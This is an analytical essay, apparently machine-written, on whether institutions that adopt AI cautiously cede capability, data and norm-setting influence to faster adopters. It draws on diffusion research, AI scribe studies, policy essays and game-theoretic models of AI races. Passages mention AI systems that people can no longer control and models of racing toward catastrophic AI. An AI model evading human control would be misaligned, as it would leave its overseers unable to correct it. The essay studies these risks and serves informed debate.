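# Does careful adoption of AI hand influence to less careful institutions?

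## What the question means and how technologies spread

Institutions adopt artificial intelligence (AI) at different speeds. Some public agencies, hospitals and regulated firms test, approve and document a tool before their staff may use it, while other organisations install it as soon as a supplier offers it. The delay may only inconvenience the slower institutions, or skill, records and a say over what counts as acceptable use may pass to less careful organisations.

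Suppose two hospitals in one city are considering an ambient AI scribe, software that records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the medical record. The first hospital installs it immediately. The second spends a year comparing drafts with recordings, checking whether errors are more common for patients with strong accents, and writing a consent form. What has the second hospital lost by the end of that year?

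Spending a year checking AI scribes before adopting them may lose doctors very little time. The review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* includes a study of 3,442 physicians in which note-writing fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per patient for those with a scribe and from 5.0 to 4.7 for those without one, a difference of about 12 seconds per patient. Scribes may save more time in emergency departments. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that documentation took 72.6 seconds less per patient with a scribe, though the study used past records and was not a trial. That is about 24 minutes over an eight-hour shift if the doctor uses the scribe for all 20 patients. Another review, *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, cites work across several sites that found 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system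 for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. It also cautions that scribe notes can include invented content and omit real content, which is the reason for the year of checks.

Other losses are harder to time. Doctors at the quick hospital have had a year's practice with the tool, and the hospital or its supplier has a year of recordings and corrections. Patients in the city have already signed its consent form, good or bad. But *Beyond human ears*, a 2025 article on the risks of scribes, notes that the major vendors of electronic health records have built scribes into their own platforms, so the waiting hospital may only need to switch one on. How much of the quick hospital's advantage is real, and how much lasts through the following year, depends on how technologies spread and what their users gain from them.

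### The S-shaped curve

The sociologist Everett Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, defines diffusion as the process by which members of a social system communicate a new idea to one another through certain channels over time. Diffusion thus happens across a whole population. A single institution adopts a technology when it puts it to regular use in its own work, so a company that builds or sells scribes has not adopted them by doing so.

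Rogers takes his central example from a 1943 study of hybrid seed corn by the rural sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, who interviewed 259 farmers in two Iowa communities. By 1933, after five years, only 10 percent had planted the new seed. The figure reached 40 percent by 1936, and by 1941 all but two farmers had adopted it. Plotted by year, the running total forms an S-shaped curve that stays flat for a long time, rises steeply, and levels off as few non-adopters remain. Rogers puts the take-off for innovations in general at about 10 to 20 percent adoption, and he attributes it to imitation. The typical Iowa farmer first heard of the seed from a salesman, but neighbours were most often the ones who persuaded him.

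A simple model gives the same shape. Let p be the share of the population that has adopted, and let new adoptions each year be proportional to p × (1 − p). Growth is slow while p is near zero because there are few adopters to copy, fastest when p reaches one half, and slow again near one because few people remain to persuade. How far a delay sets an adopter back relative to others therefore depends on when it happens. In 1933, nine in ten of an Iowa farmer's neighbours had not adopted either, but if he kept waiting, roughly another tenth of them moved ahead of him in each of the next three years.

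Rogers also sorts adopters by when they adopt. JoVE's *Diffusion of Innovation* gives the usual shares as innovators (the first 2.5 percent), early adopters (13.5 percent), an early majority (34 percent), a late majority (34 percent) and laggards (16 percent). These shares come from dividing a bell curve of adoption dates at two and one standard deviations before the average, at the average, and at one standard deviation after it. The categories depend only on adoption dates, and University of Wisconsin Extension notes that a person can fall into different categories for different innovations. Likewise, a hospital could be early to adopt AI scribes and late to adopt software that predicts which patients will deteriorate.

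A coarser sorting into three groups is enough for institutions and AI. Early adopters use AI now, fast followers plan to within about a year, and delayed adopters have no plan to do so soon. "Early adopter" here is broader than Rogers's category of the same name, which covers 13.5 percent of adopters.

### Having a tool and using it

The average Iowa farmer in the study took three or four years to go from his first hybrid planting, usually a trial plot of about an acre, to planting hybrids on all his corn land. A survey that counted anyone with a trial plot as an adopter would have considerably overstated the change.

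AI shows the same gap. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults in the United States had used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) for work in the past week, but it assisted only 6.3 percent of work hours. Both figures are based on workers' reports of their own use, not on what employers have adopted, so they may include shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without their organisation's approval.

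Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), who ran that survey, call adoption "widespread but shallow" in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* They suggest it might deepen because people make a one-time effort to learn the tool where the benefit is plain, then carry the skill to other tasks. Experienced users apply generative AI to more of their tasks, and workers whose jobs include a task where it is common are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. This evidence is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. If the explanation is right, an institution that starts early gains practice that spreads well beyond its first task.

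Organisations add a step that single farmers do not have. Rogers distinguishes decisions that each person makes freely from those that an authority makes for everybody, and from contingent decisions, where people can choose only after their organisation has chosen. Decisions about scribes are usually contingent, because the hospital buys the scribe and each doctor then decides how often to use it. A hospital that buys a year earlier than another may therefore gain much less than a year of extra use. Rogers found that authority decisions are the fastest kind, but that members may get round them in practice. The amount of use also affects the results. In one small study in the digital-scribe review, 19 clinicians who used their scribe in more than 60 percent of visits saved 1.8 minutes a visit, compared with 12 seconds in the larger group. This is weak evidence, because the study was small,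 followed only keen users and had no comparison group.

### Capability, data and norms

Influence, here, covers three things that an institution might gain by using AI and fail to gain by waiting.

Capability is skill with AI and the results that come from it. For example, caseworkers at a benefits agency who use a language model to summarise claims learn over some months which kinds of claim the summaries get wrong and when to go back to the full file. An agency without that experience has to judge the next product largely from the supplier's description. It lacks what organisation researchers call absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise and use outside knowledge, which depends on what an organisation already knows.

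Data means the records that use produces. Each time a hospital doctor uses an AI scribe, the visit leaves a recording, a draft and the doctor's corrections, and those corrections are useful for improving the software. Better software attracts more doctors, who produce more corrections, which creates a data feedback loop. Whether the hospital benefits depends on the contract, since the supplier may be the one that keeps and learns from the records. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a scribe whose code is open, so a health system could in principle run it on its own terms and decide where the recordings go.

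Norm-setting means shaping what other people treat as acceptable. A bank that is among the first to screen loan applications with AI has to decide whether to tell applicants, what reason to give for a rejection, and when a member of staff reviews the file. If customers and supervisors grow used to its choices, later banks will start from them. Norm-setting depends less on using the technology than the other two kinds of influence do. *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box* (Lewis, 2026) argues for rules on patient privacy and control over recordings before scribes become compulsory, and someone without a scribe can make that argument. Regulators and professional bodies can also set norms from outside. An institution can therefore be behind on capability and data but have a large say over norms, or the reverse.

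### Slow, careful and first

Much of the disagreement about careful adoption comes from treating slowness as a sign of care. Here, a careful institution is one that tests AI before and after deployment, discloses its use and accepts limits on it, however quickly it adopts. A central part of this is local evaluation, which means testing a tool for accuracy and bias on the institution's own data, then monitoring it once staff rely on it. Adoption can also be slow because of procurement rules, old computer systems that cannot connect to the new tool, or staff shortages. If one hospital installs an AI scribe a year late because it first checked a thousand notes, and another does so because it was waiting for funding, only the first has learned how well the scribe works.

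Rogers describes a case in which adoption was slow but not careful. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice every day to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while scurvy had killed 110 of the 278 men on the other three by the halfway point of the voyage. In 1747 an experiment by the naval physician James Lind also showed that citrus worked against scurvy. The Royal Navy adopted citrus 194 years after Lancaster's experiment, in 1795. Rogers attributes the delay to competing remedies, each with its supporters, and to Lind's modest standing in naval medicine. He notes that the Navy readily accepted new ships and guns in the meantime.

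Modern data can also make it hard to tell why adoption is low. Bick and colleagues find that clerical and administrative workers use generative AI less than predictions of its usefulness would suggest, and say this may be because of modest technology skills or because of compliance or data privacy barriers. The low adoption rate alone does not show whether the cause is a lack of skill or a deliberate safeguard. Testing also does not have to mean a late start, since every farmer in the Iowa study, including the earliest adopters, first tried the new seed on part of his land.

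Less careful institutions can be public or closely regulated, and many of them mean well. A private hospital chain may test its AI scribe thoroughly, while a public agency may buy a chatbot and never check its answers. A bank can be strict about lending models, which supervisors examine, and lax about the tool that drafts its letters to customers. In Iowa, the first farmers to adopt differed from later ones in having larger farms, higher incomes and more schooling, and Rogers does not describe them as reckless. Cost also explains some late adoption. Large commercial growers in California took up mechanical tomato pickers quickly. Small growers fell behind because they could not afford the machines, not because they were too cautious, and thousands of them had to leave tomato production.

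Adopting a technology first is also a poor predictor of influence. According to Rogers, members of a group often see its most innovative member as a deviant with little credibility. Opinion leaders, his term for the people others copy, keep that position partly by following the group's norms. He describes a health worker who spent two years urging households in a Peruvian village of 200 families to boil their drinking water and persuaded eleven. The women she concentrated on included one whom the neighbours considered sickly and another they considered an outsider, and nobody followed their example.

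Legal Evolution, a site about change in the legal profession, argues that institutions that lead opinion in a tradition-bound field may adopt only with the early majority. Its examples are the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore and Harvard Law School, which others copy although neither has a reputation for adopting early. It also quotes Rogers's warning that when a leader moves too fast, "followers may begin to doubt his or her judgment". On this view, a respected hospital that waits a year may shape local practice more than an obscure one that adopts right away. This advantage is limited to setting norms, because the obscure hospital still gains skill and records from its AI scribe even if others don't admire it.

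### The argument in five premises

The claim that careful adoption hands influence to less careful institutions consists of several linked claims. Premises 1 to 4 describe the problem, and premise 5 gives the usual remedy, which is to adopt sooner. A reader can accept the first four premises and still reject the remedy.

1. Careful institutions adopt later because of their care. If budgets or old computer systems cause the delay, then cutting back on tests would save little time, and the sensible response is to fix the budgets and the systems.
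2. Use builds capability, data and norm-setting power. This has to hold for regular use and not just for purchase, and the gains have to reach the adopter, not only its supplier.
3. An early lead lasts. A data feedback loop could make it last, and so could lock-in, a state in which switching away from an early choice costs too much even if a better one exists. Without something of the kind, the waiting hospital catches up soon after it installs its scribe.
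4. Those who adopt first are less careful. If early adopters test and disclose as well as anyone, influence moves to them with no fall in standards. The same premise decides how much a refusal matters. Replacement, where another actor does what a careful actor declined to do, is worse than the careful actor doing it only if the other actor takes less care.
5. A careful institution could adopt early and stay careful. The remedy is strategic early adoption, which means taking up AI sooner than one's own needs require in order to keep influence over how it is used. If haste wears down the testing, the institution that hurries in to protect good practice ends up as one more careless adopter.

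## The case that caution gives influence away

Lizka Vaintrob (2025) makes the fullest case that slow adopters lose influence in *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. She argues that United States federal agencies are falling behind private companies in their use of AI, and that a growing gap would leave the agencies unable to handle the dangers AI brings and would weaken democratic institutions.

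Her definition of adoption ranges from one official using a chatbot to whole processes running on AI, such as a securities regulator's system that scans for market manipulation. She focuses mostly on civilian agencies, which are slower than the military to adopt AI, but thinks much of the argument also applies to other democracies, state governments and non-governmental organisations that serve the public. A good part of the essay covers what can go wrong when agencies hurry, and she does not argue for speed regardless of the risks.

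### What delay costs a government

The worst outcome, in her view, would be a government that cannot respond to dangers from AI itself, such as large-scale conflict, the breakdown of economic and social institutions, and AI systems that people can no longer control. These problems could arrive quickly and be hard for officials to understand, and the extra administrative work would take up time they needed for the response. Regulators without good compliance tools might also lose track of what AI companies and their systems were doing. For example, if companies start using AI to draft their regulatory filings and the filings become ten times as long, officials who still read every page by hand must either skim or fall years behind.

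An agency cannot fix this once the danger appears, because it first has to hire and vet people, train existing staff and update sensitive systems. Vaintrob accepts that even a government well equipped with AI could respond badly because of poor judgement, political polarisation or short-sighted incentives.

Democratic bodies could also lose power to groups that use AI better. Such a company may earn large profits and spend them on politics, or use AI directly in its lobbying. An AI supplier can also exploit an agency's dependence to escape oversight or obtain favourable policies if the agency has no experienced staff, cannot compare rival products and cannot run systems itself. Vaintrob suggests that Microsoft may already benefit from a similar dependence. According to a note to her essay, Microsoft supplies around 85 percent of the US government's office software.

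Power can also shift within government without anyone intending it. An office with AI can take on more work, so responsibilities gradually move to it from offices without AI. Vaintrob reports that the Department of Defense accounts for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, although it has historically made up a minority of federal spending on information technology. That is consistent with her concern, but contracts measure spending, not authority. She has less evidence on lobbying. Her argument there depends on whether lobbyists use AI more effectively than the officials they lobby, but she compares government only with private industry in general.

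Slow adoption now may also lead to reckless adoption later. An agency that starts early can build expertise, develop its own tools, test them repeatedly and add safeguards as it learns. One that waits will still face growing pressure to automate, and a crisis may then push it to cut corners on security and testing. Vaintrob expects fewer companies to dominate frontier AI by then, which will leave agencies with less bargaining power. The systems will also be more capable and act more independently, so deploying them without thorough tests will be more dangerous.

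Critics object that a conspicuous failure seems more likely to put officials off AI than to make them rush into it. But officials could rush if the failure came from not having modern tools. For example, foreign hackers might break into an outdated federal network, and the White House might then order every agency to install AI defences within a month. Critics also rightly object that Vaintrob gives no evidence that gradual adoption is safer, so that claim remains a plausible conjecture.

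Her point that integration takes a long time has better support. A note to the essay cites Wired's report on a tool that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, wanted for navigating another agency's main portal. Staff would first have had to map every database and describe its contents by hand, so a project that sounds simple could take years.

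### Is there a gap, and will it grow?

Vaintrob expects the gap to widen because most causes of slow adoption are old and will not go away by themselves. Agencies have few technical experts, too little money for new systems and convoluted purchasing rules. Their computers are outdated and must meet strict security requirements. Staff who try something new risk blame if it fails and gain little if it works, and legal requirements add to the burden. AI also needs well-organised data, but much government data is sensitive, subject to inconsistent rules or not yet digital.

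By contrast, companies that succeed with AI gain profits and expertise that make their next project easier, and those that do not adapt lose out to competitors. Technology firms may also get the newest models early. If AI improves at an accelerating rate, even a constant delay leaves an agency further behind in capability over time. Vaintrob acknowledges that the gap might not widen if AI adoption becomes a top national priority, if AI progress stalls, or if government takes more direct control of AI development.

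Her evidence for a gap is indirect. She reports that private job listings are four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, though the figures in her note (2 percent of private listings by 2023 and about 0.25 percent of public ones) imply eight times. Either way, listings measure hiring of AI specialists, and an agency that buys AI from contractors may use plenty of it without hiring any.

In a late-2024 survey by Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing, 12 percent of 839 public-sector IT decision-makers said their organisation had adopted generative AI. Another survey found that over 28 percent of American adults used it for work. The two figures measure different things, because the first covers adoption by organisations and the second covers use by individuals, which may include use without their employer's approval. The Amazon respondents also included people from education,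 health care and non-profits, so that survey was not specifically about the federal government.

Newer figures are mixed. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a review of agency inventories by the think tank Brookings, counts more than 3,600 AI uses for 2025, 69 percent more than in 2024 and five times the 2023 figure. Some of the rise probably comes from clearer reporting rules, and nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status were still pilots or at an earlier stage.

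Two other surveys suggest that governments are less far behind than Vaintrob thinks, but both are weak evidence. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 countries in this group of mostly rich democracies use AI in at least one area of government. That is a low bar, and the United States did not take part in the survey. CIO Africa's *Government AI predictions for 2026* reports a survey that found governments use generative AI as much as other industries do, or more, but the survey was commissioned by SAS, which sells AI software.

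Vaintrob's worry about talent has held up best. Brookings found that federal job listings mentioning AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, then fell along with federal hiring in general. Between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026, agencies advertised only 160 full-time posts that explicitly required AI expertise. Staff cuts in early 2025 may also have removed some of the experts agencies had just hired. US agencies seem to be using more AI while recruiting fewer people who understand it. More adoption would not close this gap, which is different from the one Vaintrob describes.

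### The risks of haste

Vaintrob concedes that fast adoption carries several risks. People who control a government's AI systems might use them to reach sensitive data, or build in behaviour that later officials cannot easily change. Agencies might rely on AI so heavily that they stop supervising AI companies properly. They might also accept less reliable systems for the sake of efficiency. Automated military systems might escalate a conflict, and other countries could see American adoption as a threat and hurry to match it. Government demand could also draw more investment into AI, which would leave society less time to prepare.

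Even steady adoption could dull officials' sense of the risks, or make them want more automation than they can safely handle. She thinks care can reduce these risks but not remove them. Because agencies drop burdensome safeguards under pressure, she favours a few strong safeguards, along with measures that improve both speed and safety.

The Department of War (2026), the renamed US Department of Defense, has adopted the argument for speed without these concessions. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senior leaders that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means that an AI system does what its operators intend. He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

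Vaintrob recommends more testing of AI before agencies use it in high-stakes areas. Hegseth's memorandum includes testing and certification among the "blockers" that his department must eliminate where they slow experiments and fielding. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he also said the department now treats such barriers as operational risks. By Vaintrob's figures, the department already buys more AI than any other part of government. It justifies speed by citing a race with foreign adversaries, which gives it no obvious point at which to slow down and test.

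### Hospitals and banks

The argument also applies to hospitals, banks and other regulated firms. An institution with no experience of AI may make poor purchases, supervise the systems badly and have little to contribute when others write the standards.

In a Black Book Research survey of 182 hospital leaders, described by the research company Advisory Board (2025), eighty percent said it was hard to verify vendors' claims about AI without formal governance. Seventy percent had seen at least one AI pilot fail because of weak measures of success, a poor fit with how staff worked, or gaps in the data. A failed pilot can teach a hospital what to ask the next vendor, which favours an early start. But the leaders found that they lacked a formal process for checking claims, and a hospital can set one up before it buys anything.

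Supervision takes money as well as experience. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) have asked each hospital to measure the accuracy, errors and bias of its AI tools over time. Big academic centres can do this, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), but nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. In the Black Book survey, large health systems allocated a median of 6.8 percent of their IT quality or safety budgets to AI governance, compared with 2.3 percent at small hospitals.

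In the American Hospital Association's *AI Governance for Rural Hospitals* (2026), Rachelle Schultz of Winona Health, a small rural hospital, describes the difficulty of writing rules for AI while starting to use it. She compares this to "building the plane as we fly", although the hospital reviews every outside product before bringing it in.

It is less clear that using AI teaches an institution to supervise it. Hospitals that had built their own predictive models were more likely to evaluate models locally, according to research by Nong and her team reported in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). But so were hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger systems, and money may explain all three patterns.

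An organization may learn much less from buying a finished product than from building one. Where federal agencies disclosed who developed their AI, Brookings found contractors involved in 72 percent of the uses in full deployment, compared with about half of those at earlier stages. If a contractor's staff do most of the work, they will probably learn the most from it.

Experienced institutions often write the standards. Singapore's central bank published a toolkit on managing AI risk that 24 leading banks, insurers and other firms helped write, with case studies from their own work (Yeo, 2026, *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*). A bank that starts using AI next year will probably begin from those examples. In the United States, CHAI has 3,000 member organisations, and the Joint Commission (2025) says that it and CHAI are "setting the standards for AI adoption in healthcare".

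Late adopters can still take part if the organisers invite them. CHAI has set up working groups with federally qualified health centres, which are publicly funded clinics in poorer areas, so that its guidance suits more than just big health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. The Singapore firms may owe their place more to their size than to an early start.

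### Who makes the case, and who profits from it

The Trump administration has made faster AI adoption official policy. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* says slow adoption in large organisations is holding back the technology's potential more than any shortage of tools. It names health care as especially slow and calls for a "try-first" culture. It lists a lack of clear standards for governance and risk among the causes of slow adoption. If that is right, clearer rules would help hospitals adopt AI faster.

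In 2024, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems, up from 66 percent a year earlier, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* from ASTP/ONC, the US health department's technology office. In *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap*, the American Hospital Association, which represents buyers of AI rather than sellers, says predictive AI is becoming "table stakes" and warns of a digital divide. The health department has also asked the public how to accelerate AI in clinical care, and the association replied in *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026).

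Some supporters of faster adoption would earn money from it. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) includes praise from the chip designer Arm and from Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box. The consultancy EY, which has a practice in government AI, warns in *The transformative power of data and AI* that the cost of inaction "is increasing daily". Their financial interest does not make the argument wrong, but a sentence like EY's gives readers no way to check it.

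Public bodies and think tanks tend to make this case with qualifications. The OECD (2025) lists a widening gap between public and private capacity as one risk of not adopting AI, alongside the risks of adopting it badly. The eolas Magazine account of the same work says the risk of inaction "may outweigh" the risks of adoption. ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index* (2026) argues that governments now have to decide how to adopt AI, not whether to.

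In *AI in government*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center, Ann Lewis (2026) criticizes "excessive risk management", rigid hierarchies and departments that do not work together. She thinks AI may make government's inefficiencies worse if those habits stay. Her version of the argument comes closest to saying that caution itself is the problem.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that adoption could make governments less willing to regulate AI. If an AI product that thousands of officials rely on proved dangerous, a ban would stop their work, so they would have a reason to oppose it. Vaintrob recognises the danger of depending on suppliers. A defender of adoption can reply that a government without skilled staff is worse off, since it must trust companies' accounts of their products or depend on a single supplier. That is a reason to hire people who can test AI, but not a reason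 for the government to use AI widely, because a regulator can examine a product without using it in its own work.

Others think governments lack the will to regulate AI, not the competence. On this view, better tools would make little difference to a legislature that does not want to act. Competence and will are somewhat linked, because distrust of government's ability is a common argument against giving it new powers. But changing public opinion would take years of better performance, which is too slow if the dangers are as close as Vaintrob fears.

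A stronger government can also do more harm. A tool that finds benefit fraud faster could serve an unjust policy just as well. Vaintrob acknowledges in a note to her essay that automation could make very harmful government decisions persist, but she leaves the problem out of scope. The problem matters a great deal to her claim about democracy, since AI may strengthen the officials in power without strengthening the courts or legislatures that check them.

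The critics have a strong case against Vaintrob's backstops. She suggests that outside experts prepare emergency teams and ready-made tools in case agencies have to adopt AI in a hurry. But an agency would still have to approve the tools, buy them and train staff to use them during the crisis, and these are the steps that make government slow.

The best reply is to complete the legal steps beforehand. Existing law lets experts join an agency on secondment, which avoids a software purchase. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise private bodies to certify AI developers who volunteer for oversight. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse. If such bodies existed before a crisis, no agency would have to set them up during one. But the plan needs a new statute, and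 it would help government supervise developers rather than repair an agency's own outdated systems.

### Which premises matter most

Vaintrob's argument depends little on premise 1, that careful institutions adopt AI later because they are careful. Most of the causes she lists for slow adoption are shortages of talent, money and modern computers, and a risk-averse official may avoid AI without testing it. Slow governments are also not always careful. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the "high-impact" AI uses deployed in 2025, meaning uses that are the main basis for important decisions, lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Only 14 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey require a risk assessment before deployment. Vaintrob may still be right that slow agencies lose influence, but her evidence does not show that careful testing slows them down.

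Her argument depends only partly on premise 4, that early adopters are less careful. A company that outpaces its regulator may test its AI thoroughly and still answer to shareholders instead of voters.

Premise 3, that an early lead lasts, matters much more because her arguments about AI-driven dangers and democratic standing both rely on it. If a late agency could buy the same tools and catch up within a year, delay would do serious harm only if a crisis came during that year. Premise 3 also depends on premise 2, that use builds capability, data and norm-setting power, and government's heavy use of contractors casts some doubt on whether premise 2 holds there.

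Vaintrob's argument about rushed adoption would hold even if leads faded quickly, because it compares an agency's careful start today with its own hurried start later. But it depends on premise 5, that an institution can adopt early and stay careful. If the pressure to move early pushes agencies to drop their tests, as Hegseth invites the military to do in his memorandum, the rushed adoption she fears happens sooner.

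## The case that caution keeps influence

A hospital or agency that refuses to rush AI adoption may end up with more say over the technology than one that adopts it quickly to protect good practice. Some who hold this view think slow uptake is how societies learn to use risky tools. Others think an institution judges a product better when it does not depend on it, or worry that a respected institution's early purchase will encourage less careful ones to buy. Still others doubt that there is a race worth winning.

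### Slow uptake where errors are costly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend slow uptake in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform economies. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations change how they work. Better methods do little to speed up that last stage.

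Factories are the main example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed in productivity figures. Owners gained much only when they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently. An owner who bought motors early but kept the old layout gained little from the head start.

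Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can injure people. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most of about 50 applications of machine learning that predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models are harder to check in advance. Epic, which supplies hospital record systems, sold a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test scores partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. A hospital can catch this kind of error by evaluating the tool locally with the alerts switched off.

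A careful company can also keep its market. The essay compares four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo expanded conservatively and has the best safety outcomes of the four. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, also aggressive, faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of the difference. Four companies are a small sample, though, and because Waymo was careful without staying off the roads, the comparison is stronger evidence against carelessness than for waiting.

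This case also depends on careless companies facing the consequences of their own mistakes. In the garment, meatpacking and steamboat industries, companies competed by cutting safety at the expense of workers and customers, until regulation made the companies bear the consequences. Social media has not had that correction, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a recommendation algorithm. When an AI tool drafts a wrong drug dose, the harm is easier to trace, as it is in a car crash. But if a tool ranks job applicants slightly unfairly for years, the harm is harder to trace, as with social media, and a careful employer could lose ground to a careless one for a long time before anyone noticed.

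The essay's evidence on the speed of adoption has held up reasonably well. It cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The St. Louis Fed's newer figure for work hours is higher but still small. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a reply to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor add that headline figures don't show what people do with the tools. In one survey, most American doctors reported using AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

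Still, Epic's sepsis tool reached hospital wards with its flaw uncorrected, despite slow uptake. The historical pattern could also break. In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. An institution that had planned for decades of adjustment might then have only a few years.

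### Judging a product without depending on it

Officials who rely on a product have a reason to oppose a ban on it. The regulators who revoked Cruise's licence did not run a fleet of its cars themselves, so they had no service to keep running and no bad purchase to defend. Aviation regulators have shown similar independence. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, they have held AI to existing safety standards rather than lowering them to encourage adoption.

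Buyers also have bargaining power to protect. Before a hospital signs a contract for an AI scribe, it can ask the supplier for error rates by accent, control of the recordings and the right to leave with its notes intact. The supplier may agree because it wants the sale. Two years later, when 2,000 doctors have stopped typing their own notes, the hospital has much less to bargain with. Late buyers may also get a better or cheaper product.

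People who pause their work on a technology can sometimes write its rules. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the technology's risks, gives an example in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work and then drew up guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. They had this influence because they understood the research better than anyone else. Avoiding AI scribes would not give a hospital similar authority if nobody on its staff understood them.

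Dependence on a tool also comes less from when an institution adopts it than from how the institution uses it and what the contract allows. A hospital that tries an AI scribe in two clinics for six months, and keeps its old way of writing notes everywhere else, can still stop using it. The risk of dependence is therefore a strong argument against early adoption across a whole institution, but a fairly weak one against an early trial.

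### Races whose prize harms everyone

The usual reason for hurrying is fear that a more careless actor will take the lead instead. In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace questions this reasoning for the companies and countries that build AI. She compares them to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person sprints because another, Bob, might sprint too and would probably be less careful.

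Her 2022 essay works through this as a series of games. In an arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and whoever ends up with more weapons takes the other player's ten units. Building is better whatever the other player does. It gains 9 instead of 0 if the other player doesn't build, and loses 1 instead of 10 if they do. Now suppose that any building destroys everything both players own. A player who builds loses 11 whatever the other does, while a player who abstains loses nothing if the other also abstains and 10 if the other builds, so neither has a reason to build.

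Between these extremes, Grace sets the chance of destruction at 50 percent. Each player then does best by copying the other. If the other abstains, building is worth −1 on average and abstaining is worth 0. If the other builds, building is worth −6 and abstaining −10.

Grace's payoffs also show how the level of risk determines whether the players are in an arms race. Let q be the chance that building destroys everything. If the other player doesn't build, building is worth 9 − 20q and not building is worth 0, so building is better when q is below 45 percent. If the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10q and not building is worth −10, so building is better when q is below 90 percent. The players are therefore in an arms race only if the risk is below 45 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent, each wants to stop if the other will, and reaching an understanding may be worth more than speed.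 She stresses that the numbers are made up and that real stakes would change these thresholds.

Economists have since found the same division in more detailed models. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that when risk is low, each of two AI firms keeps developing regardless of what its rival does, and when risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. Restraint depends on each firm seeing quickly that the other has stopped. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), they find that keeping new capabilities secret until release makes restraint harder to sustain.

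*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than Grace does. It finds that if coming first brings a large enough advantage, players race however big the shared catastrophe would be. This may be because, as in Grace's own game, a player who expects the rival to build is exposed to the catastrophe anyway, so holding back gives little protection.

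*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model that has shaped much of this debate. It assumes that several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus the safety precautions it takes, and the highest score wins. Disaster is more likely the fewer precautions the winner took, and it leaves every team with nothing. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). Suppose capability can vary as much as safety can, enmity is 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because the leader cuts precautions when the runner-up is close behind.

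Racing may not be the best response even to a rival who is racing. Grace models a case that seems to favour racing. Unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival does no safety work and has somewhat worse judgement, and a player who works only on safety cuts their chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero. But half of that player's safety work also benefits the rival. The player's best choice in the model is still to put everything into safety, because a half-safe win by the rival is better than an unsafe win of their own.

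### From building AI to using it

Grace writes about building AI, and part of her argument does not apply to institutions that only use it. The failure she describes would harm everyone, whereas a hospital that buys a bad AI scribe mainly harms its own patients.

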